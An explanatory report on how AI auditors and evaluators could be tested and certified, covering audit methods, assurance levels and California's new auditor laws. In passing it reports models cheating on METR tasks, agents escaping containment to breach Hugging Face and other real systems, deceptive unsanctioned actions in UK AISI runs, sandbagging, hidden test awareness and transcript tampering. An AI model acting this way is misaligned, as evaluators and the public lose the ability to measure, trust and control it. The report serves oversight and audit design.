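# Testing and certifying the people who audit and evaluate AI systems

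## What does it mean to certify an AI auditor?

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI system, or the company that built it, against stated claims, standards or laws. The auditor does this on behalf of customers, insurers, regulators or the public. Certifying an auditor means formally stating, usually after a test, that the person is competent to do the work. Accountants, doctors, engineers and lawyers have worked under similar arrangements for a century or more. AI auditing has only a few, all of them new, yet governments and the largest American developers began to rely on outside auditors in 2026.

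### Audits and evaluations

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, often as synonyms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates them. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation running it. Verification is narrower and means confirming one claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that outsiders can trust the information or know that the organisation meets a standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups all of this under "third-party assessment". An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but a test of a model is not by itself an audit. In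 what follows, an AI evaluator is someone who tests what a system can do and how it behaves.

In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces on the way to an answer). The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270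 hours, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have reported a time horizon more than twenty times the one from METR's standard method.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an audit, though METR calls it a pilot assessment. It covers four companies rather than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The assessment gave the companies more leeway than a full audit would. By METR's own account, any company could have withdrawn silently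 before approving the release of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

Several different kinds of organisation audit and evaluate AI systems. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the small specialist organisations, which CNBC (2026) reports are mostly nonprofits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Among the commercial testers, Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, and Vals AI, which builds tests of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. Accounting, consulting and certification firms are also entering the field. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, is placing staff inside Anthropic, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells AI assurance. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI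 Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release.

People who audit and evaluate AI systems have different kinds of training. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues expect the same difficulty and suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for a team of specialists. The auditor is therefore often several people, which complicates any plan to certify individuals.

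### Why demand rose in 2026

Outside evaluators were a small part of the industry and drew fairly little attention until the late summer of 2026, when a run of accidents made them prominent. OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write the post-mortem. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of models acting beyond the intended boundaries of a test. The company attributed these to the test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities, which meant that the way an outsider sets up a test had itself become a safety matter.

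In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. In a voluntary accord released on 29 September, the White House asked developers to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

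At about the same time, California enacted one law on standards for "independent verification organisations", its term for the auditors it will designate, and another that creates a registry. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would write outside testing into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation.

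Little of this settled who is fit to do the work. Desai complains that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint looks fair, given that the accord is one page long. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who licenses the auditors among the questions awaiting the next Congress.

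### Registration, certification, accreditation and licensing

Four forms of official recognition are on offer, and they differ mainly in what happens to someone who fails.

| | Who or what comes under review | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person or organisation | The keeper of a public list, usually without a test of competence | No entry on the list; the law behind the list determines whether the applicant may still work |
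| Certification | A person | A certification body | No certificate; the person may still work unless a law, employer or client insists on one |
| Accreditation | An organisation that audits, tests or certifies | An accreditation body | No recognition; the organisation can usually carry on without it, with less credibility |
| Licensing | A person or organisation | The state, or a body acting under its authority | The work is illegal |

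These categories overlap when a law combines two of them. If a statute allows only certified people to sign an audit, the certificate works as a licence. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license verification organisations outright. Registration can be almost worthless as evidence of skill, or quite demanding, depending on what the registry requires.

ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* describes a certificate from a training course as a credential for finishing a programme and achieving its learning outcomes. Certification, as the term is used here, instead requires a body to judge the person against a standard of competence, regardless of where they learned the job.

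ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the international standard for certifying people, distinguishes between qualification and competence, a distinction missing from much of the debate about AI auditors. Qualification means demonstrated education, training or work experience. Competence means the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and an examination can measure it by written, oral, practical or observational means. A rule that requires a computer science degree and five years in security is a rule about qualification. It may be sensible, but someone can satisfy it and still miss the cheating in METR's software tasks.

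Certification also has a scope, which the same standard defines as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the certified person can perform competently. A client learns very little from the title "certified AI auditor" without knowing the scope, because a person who can test a model for hacking ability may not know how to check a company's incident records.

### The chain of trust

A certificate is worth no more than the body that issued it, so someone has to check the certifiers. The usual arrangement looks like this:

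**accreditation body** (ISO/IEC 17011) → recognises a **certification body** (ISO/IEC 17024 for certifying people, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying companies' management systems) → which certifies a **person or company**

The number beside each body is the standard it has to meet. PECB's *About Certification* describes a real chain that ends with a person. IAS, the International Accreditation Service, accredits PECB, which certifies individuals. For a company, the chain typically ends with a certificate that its management system (its policies and routines for running part of its business) meets a standard such as ISO 9001, on quality. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes these standards, alone or jointly with a sister body, but does not certify anyone.

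Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation, and there is no higher inspector of the same kind above them. European Accreditation explains that ISO/IEC 17011 is also the standard for these peer evaluations.

Accreditation bodies normally recheck certification bodies every year, and DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* notes that a certification body can lose its accreditation if it stops meeting the requirements. Those requirements changed in March 2026, when the first new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 since 2012 came out. IAS (2026) has told the bodies it accredits for certifying people that they must move to the new edition within a 36-month transition period to keep their status. However, ISO lets each certification body decide whether to seek accreditation, and nothing in the standards prevents an unaccredited company from selling a certificate in AI auditing.

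An outside body examines individual AI auditors before certifying them. When a firm audits companies and certifies their management systems, an accreditation body inspects how the firm selects, trains and monitors its auditors, but need not examine each of them. Laws that recognise only organisations therefore leave much of the judgement about individual competence to the employer.

The chain also cannot supply the content of a test. ISO/IEC 17024 covers how a certification body should develop and run a scheme (the rules and competence criteria for one occupation), but someone who understands AI auditing still has to work out those criteria.

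### Two uses of "accreditation"

The word "accreditation" can be confusing because writers apply it to people as well as organisations. *Accreditation vs Certification*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, notes that the two terms are often used interchangeably, but places accreditation one level above certification. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose a "Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program" with a foundational tier for individuals, covering baseline competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Organisations could then earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality management. In ISO terminology, the individuals in this plan would be certified and only the organisations accredited.

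From here on, people receive certification and organisations receive accreditation. "Licensing" applies only where the law forbids the work to everyone else.

### The timing question

Suppose a machine-learning engineer joins an audit firm and wants to become a certified AI auditor. There are three points at which the examination could come:

- **Before any practice.** The engineer must pass before doing any work on a real audit.
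- **Before independent practice.** The engineer can start on real audits at once, under a qualified person who answers for the work, and can sit the examination at any time. A pass is necessary before working alone or signing a conclusion.
- **After supervised practice.** The engineer must complete a set period of supervised audit work before being allowed to sit the examination at all.

Under either of the last two rules, a newcomer may have done a year of real audits before taking the test, but only one of the rules makes that year compulsory. ISO/IEC 17024 permits all three rules, since it defines a candidate as someone who has met the application requirements and allows those to include prerequisites. A scheme could also split the examination into a written paper at entry and a practical one later.

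A regulator could accredit a firm before its staff are certified, based on its procedures and record, and let it train people who have yet to take any test. Or the regulator could wait until enough of the firm's staff hold certificates, which Brundage and colleagues can be read as proposing. Their plan would still let people without a credential work in limited roles, such as technical analysis, so newcomers could learn on real audits before certification.

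A certification scheme cannot start if candidates must complete supervised practice at an accredited firm and firms need certified staff to become accredited. The first auditors or firms must qualify another way. One option is grandfathering, which means granting the credential to existing practitioners without the full test. Another is temporarily accrediting firms whose staff have not yet taken the test.

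## What must someone be able to do to audit a frontier AI system?

There is not yet an agreed list of the skills an AI auditor needs. *One year on* (2026), a meeting programme from the British technology trade association techUK, lists the lack of a competency framework as one of the structural problems in the UK assurance market, which employs over 12,000 people. A consortium led by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, is writing a framework and can draw on work on AI auditor competencies at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the framework as a building block for a future certification scheme.

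Until it appears, the work itself is the best guide to what an auditor must be able to do. In an audit of a frontier system (a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of current capability) and the company that built it, a weak auditor can go wrong at every step.

| Step | Task | Skill | What a weak auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Decide which harms matter and how each could come about | Tracing a path from a company's choices to a harm | Examines the main product and misses a riskier internal model |
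| Test design | Choose tasks that measure the property in question | Checking that tasks are valid and solvable | Counts an impossible task as a lack of ability |
| Elicitation | Get the model to show the most it can do | Finding the right prompts, tools and time limits | Reports a weak attempt as a weak model |
| Statistics | Turn test runs into an estimate | Knowing what a small sample can rule out | Treats "none seen" as "none" |
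| Containment | Build an environment that limits what the model can reach | Checking every way out and watching the run | Trusts a setting that nobody has verified |
| Awareness of testing | Ask whether the model behaves differently under test | Varying the evidence and comparing behaviour | Believes the model's own explanation |
| Internal records | Reconstruct events from logs and documents | Checking that the records are complete | Accepts the sample the company chose |
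| Interviews | Learn how staff work in practice | Comparing answers with records | Writes down the policy as if it were the practice |
| Governance | Judge who can stop a release, and whether they would | Reading decisions in the light of incentives | Confirms that a policy exists |
| Secrets | Use confidential material safely | Limiting access and negotiating redactions | Leaks it, or lets secrecy hide a finding |
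| Conclusion | State what the evidence supports | Naming limits and assumptions | Turns a three-week test into a verdict on the company |

### Choosing what to examine

Threat modelling comes first because an auditor who examines the wrong risks can do everything else well and still mislead people. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended system behaviour; failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on AI. They checked these categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that they covered every case except those that involved no frontier system or did no very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower effects on society, such as people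 losing skills because they rely on AI.

Within each category, the auditor has to decide which parts of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which people draw the wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, a company may change a filter or add a tool after the test, or combine components that are safe separately but not together. It may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

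OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts that model's share of the agents involved at about 95%. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have been accurate in every detail and still missed the prototype.

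Brundage and colleagues therefore expect a lead auditor to understand models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance. Few existing methods help an auditor cover all of these areas. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that few resources for evaluating AI address both how a company develops a system and what the system then does.

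### Designing tests and reading the results

Auditors should make sure that test tasks are possible, which several evaluators failed to do. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when the attack on Hugging Face happened, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another while doing so, and eventually carried out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a separate test that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

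An auditor must be able to elicit a model's abilities, that is, get the model to show what it can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Evaluators often ask for models with their safeguards switched off because a refusal can also hide an ability.

Auditors need statistics most when their tests don't find the behaviour they are looking for. Suppose an evaluator runs a test *n* times and never sees a certain behaviour. At 95% confidence, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 122 clean runs, the model might still misbehave in about one run in 40.

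That formula assumes the runs are independent. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in other runs found and used them. Because some runs influenced others, the usual formulas would overstate how much the evaluators had learned.

Results also depend on how a behavior is defined. METR's automated classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts, but looser criteria gave about 50%. Automated classifiers also make mistakes. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had already identified, estimated how many it missed, and described the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Someone not trained to check for missed cases might have published the same counts as totals.

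### Containing the system under test

In 2026 evaluators also did harm themselves, or came close to it, while testing whether models were dangerous.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by Irregular, a commercial testing company, in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations, and in the most serious case reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

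Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented this, including checking every route to the internet before the test and monitoring the logs during it. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were out of bounds.

Anthropic's first review, which used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, was also incomplete. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this in September. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

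UK AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave agents open internet access to see what models could do under realistic conditions, and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, some involving deception. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It detected the actions through general security monitoring because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

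A checklist could have caught Anthropic and Irregular's open connection. UK AISI knew about its connection but misjudged what a new generation of models would do with it, and that kind of judgment is much harder to cover in a checklist or an examination. UK AISI and Irregular are experienced evaluators, so a test of general knowledge probably would not have prevented either mistake.

### Models that may know they are being tested

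A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who only searches transcripts for remarks about being tested will probably miss most cases.

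In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated ones. In July, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning largely at face value and judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). By September it had changed its mind, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

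Anthropic's researchers helped change the diagnosis by restarting one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in its transcript and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator must be able to design this kind of experiment, or at least know when a transcript alone is not enough.

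Even a good experiment may not settle the question. In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act in a real one.

### Records, interviews and governance

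METR's work at OpenAI shows in unusual detail what it takes to read an AI company's records. Three investigators, including a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

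The first difficulty was getting a complete set of transcripts. OpenAI initially provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Financial auditors use a similar technique to check that a company's books are complete.

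Three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

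TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor, called the result a "slop-vestigation". In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complains that flawed tools were making up for completely inadequate human time. METR would reply that the job was infeasible in that time without AI. Both points seem right. Auditors will have to supervise AI tools that are often wrong and may share the faults of the system under investigation, and few people have much practice at that.

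Access to staff helped the team understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Even so, they learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent and not, as they had thought, a stage of a project.

The investigation offers much less evidence about how to judge governance, because OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes were all out of scope. For a full audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview safety, security, policy and product staff and read release checklists and records of decisions, to see whether practice matches policy. A good auditor might pick one release and find out who saw the worst test results, when, and what they did next.

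The records an auditor needs may not exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe incomplete documentation and poor logging as major obstacles, in an industry where developers often see documentation as optional. The auditor then has to decide whether the developer was rushed or is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

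### Keeping secrets and limiting the conclusion

An auditor who cannot negotiate publication terms may end up with a finding that nobody outside the company can read. For example, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. The private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

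METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. A written examination probably could not measure how well someone resists this subtler kind of pressure.

An auditor should conclude no more than the work supports. In Brundage and colleagues' example for a short audit, the auditor reports only that three weeks of testing through the interface customers use produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They also want conclusions to lapse when the underlying assumptions stop holding, for instance because the company has changed the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, asks evaluators to document their methods,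 the exact configuration they tested and their uncertainty, but to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. Publishing every test question, for example, makes the work easy to check but also makes it easy to game the next test.

### How the skills change with the level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

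| Level | Time and cost | Access | Skills it adds | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Mainly the model's ordinary interface, plus some internal information | Testing for dangerous abilities; spotting glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, decision records and staff | Reproducing company tests; investigating sandbagging; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
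| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | Studying models' internal workings; continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Verifying hardware and cryptographic records; planning against active deception | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

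At AAL-1 the work is mostly testing, and the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. AAL-2 requires direct evidence, so skill with records and interviews becomes as important as skill with models. From AAL-3 upwards the auditor has to look for deliberate deception and needs some of the habits of a fraud investigator. AAL-4 draws on arms-control verification, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

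In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be achievable in early and late 2027 respectively, if serious investment began soon. METR's OpenAI investigation does not clearly fit any of these levels, because METR had access to raw records and staff interviews but spent only six days answering seven agreed questions.

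Examiners can watch people do AAL-1 work and base a certification test on what they see. Nobody has yet carried out an AAL-4 audit, so an exam for it would rest on guesses about the job. A certificate would also have to state the level it covers, since someone who is very good at testing a model over three weeks may not know how to find a hidden training run.

### The foundational tier and the endorsements

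Brundage and colleagues propose a credential for individuals. Above its foundational tier, they suggest specialist endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a model safe even if it pursues the wrong goals), information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The list of endorsements has some odd gaps, given what the work involves. It includes no endorsement for leading an audit, or for governance or computing hardware, both of which lead auditors are supposed to understand. The foundational tier would have to cover interviewing, statistics and reading company records, which is a lot for a baseline. The listed endorsements are only suggestions, and a certification body could easily add more.

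Brundage and colleagues also hope to recruit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could take supplementary training. If that happens, the foundational tier will matter more than the endorsements, because machine-learning researchers are more likely to lack auditing experience than knowledge of models.

### One auditor or a team?

The argument for certifying teams is that hardly anyone has all the skills an audit requires, such as assessing biological risks, inspecting a data centre and interviewing a board. SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, treats AI governance and assurance as a coordinated set of responsibilities rather than single roles. OpenAI similarly divided the outside work on the Hugging Face incident. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate key findings, while METR and Redwood assessed how the models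 behaved.

The argument for testing individuals is that specialists can each assume someone else has checked. Anthropic and Irregular both knew how to run a cybersecurity test, but a misunderstanding between them left the internet connection open. More specialists would not have helped unless one of them had been responsible for checking the connection. Brundage and colleagues name diluted accountability as a risk of using several organisations, which is one reason to have a lead auditor.

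The skills required of each person on an audit should probably depend on what that person handles. Everyone needs to keep secrets, declare conflicts of interest, recognise the limits of their own evidence and speak up when something outside their specialism looks wrong. Anyone who starts an AI agent also needs to know how to contain it and when to stop it. Anyone who turns test runs into a published figure needs to know statistics and consider whether the model detected that it was being tested. A team can leave biosecurity, cryptography and the study of a model's internal workings to specialists. The lead auditor has to choose the scope, check that the evidence is complete, judge the company's governance and notice when two specialists' findings are inconsistent.

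Requiring everyone on an audit team to pass every part of a common test could keep out a biologist whom the team needs for only two days. If the biologist only reads transcripts, confidentiality rules and supervision could be enough. Brundage and colleagues leave this kind of limited role open to people without a credential.

A small nonprofit needs auditors who can each do several jobs well, whereas a large accounting firm can hire a specialist for each one. METR sent three people to OpenAI, and between them they had to negotiate access, question researchers, check the data, supervise the AI analysis and write the report.

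## What must AI auditors prove today?

Current rules mostly apply to organisations. An audit firm tells a regulator, a client or an accreditation body how it works and whom it employs, but the people who run the tests and read the logs seldom have to demonstrate their skills. Some bodies examine individuals, but the best-known exams are voluntary, multiple-choice and focused on governance and audit method.

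### California's two laws and a proposed licence

California regulates AI auditors more closely than any other American state. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires many AI auditors to join a public registry, and SB 813, which lets auditors apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the registry as a compulsory baseline and IVO status as a voluntary tier above it. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both. In November the agency recommended going further by licensing IVOs.

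| | Registration (AB 1405) | IVO designation (SB 813) | Proposed IVO licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A person, partnership or corporation | An AI auditor, in practice an organisation | An organisation |
| Evidence of competence | Any certifications it holds, and its audit procedure | Qualifications, methods and documents the agency can check | For lawmakers to settle |
| Must auditors have it? | Yes, from 1 January 2029, for audits of compliance with state law | No | Yes, for the independent testing that the state would require |
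| How an auditor loses it | Breaking the law's rules | Conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, doubts about competence and other grounds | Too little independence or technical expertise |
| Next date | Registry opens by 1 December 2027 | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Needs legislation |

The statutes gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days after Newsom signed the laws, brought both deadlines forward but did not change the date of the ban on unregistered audits. The registry should therefore open about 13 months before it becomes illegal for unregistered firms to do the same work.

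### What registration shows

The registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to submit information including their name and contact details, the California laws under which they conduct audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, a description of their services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor with no certifications can still register, and the law does not direct the agency to test anyone.

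The operating procedure is probably the most useful item for a client. It must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. For example, a firm that advertises a test of hacking ability as reliable would have to explain why its scores are reliable. But the firm can redact trade secrets, and it doesn't have to give this explanation if it makes no such claims.

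Once an auditor has registered, the people it assigns to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. Judging the team as a whole is sensible because hardly anyone can do this work alone, but the auditor decides whether its own team is good enough. If someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate, and it may remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the violation. However, clients are unlikely to report something the team missed if they don't notice it themselves.

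The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Much of the work on frontier systems has no such standards, so the requirement adds little for now.

The rules on reporting are stronger. An auditor must state what it did not assess within the scope of the audit, and describe any material gaps in its evidence or access. An auditor that had seen only transcripts the developer selected would have to disclose that if the gap was material. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. But the auditor must give the report to the company under audit, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

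Lawmakers softened one of the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. However, anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months cannot join the audit team.

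Many people who test frontier models may never have to register. AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, although Jefferson Public Radio calls the list a registry of evaluators. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would probably fall outside the law because it did not check legal compliance. The law is more likely to cover audits of a chatbot operator's protections for children, which another new California law, SB 1119, requires, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But AB 1405 exempts any audit required by a statute that becomes operative before it does, so these audits may be exempt if SB 1119 takes effect first.

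The agency may be able to require more without another vote in the legislature. Registered auditors must follow any additional professional standards on competence that the agency adopts, which would seem to include a rule that a lead auditor hold a particular certificate. California could begin with a list and add an examination once a good one exists.

### The exception for accountants

Licensed accountants must register too, but they can meet several of the law's requirements, including those on independence and team competence, by following their profession's rules. They also have more freedom over the form of the audit report, as long as it addresses the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

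This arrangement is defensible. Accountants already answer to a body that can discipline them, and their professional code covers integrity, objectivity, competence and due care. They know how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, which many machine-learning researchers have never had to do for a client. Making them satisfy a second set of rules on the same subjects would add cost for little benefit.

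An accounting licence is evidence of competence in accounting, not in evaluating AI. An accountant may have passed a hard examination and spent years on audits without ever having to work out whether a model was unable to do a task or deliberately did badly. A general duty of competence should stop accountants from accepting work they cannot do, but it depends on their recognising what they do not know, which is harder in a new subject.

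The exception also appears to cover more than team competence. The list of duties that the law treats accountants as having met includes the agency's power to adopt additional standards. If California used that power to require an examination in AI auditing, accountants could argue that they were exempt. Their profession would then have to set a suitable test or show that its existing rules were enough.

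### What an independent verification organisation must show

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for IVO status has to show the agency qualifications that demonstrate competence. It also has to provide the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and any documentation the agency needs to verify the application. The agency has to consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment. It also has to consider conflicts of interest, independence from the company being assessed, and whether the applicant employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise".

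Most of the difficulty is that the law does not define "sufficient". The agency has until 1 May 2027 to turn the word into a criterion. It could count advanced degrees or years of experience, which are easy to check but do not prove that someone is qualified. It could read an applicant's past reports, which would favour organisations that have already had access to frontier systems and whose clients allowed them to publish. Or it could require certificates or set a practical test, if it could find or build one in time. The law does not rule out any of these options, and a sensible agency might combine them.

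The phrase "otherwise engaging" allows an IVO to rely on contractors, as METR did when it brought in a researcher from Redwood Research for its investigation at OpenAI. A small organisation can therefore assemble specialists for a single audit. But the experts whose names helped an applicant win its designation may not be the ones who do the audits, unless the agency asks who is on the team each time.

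SB 813 directs the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will help decide who is fit to audit their employers, which is a conflict of interest, although they also know better than almost anyone what an auditor can easily miss. Including competitors should make it harder for any one company to shape the criteria around its preferred auditor, but it is less of a safeguard if all the companies would prefer an easy standard.

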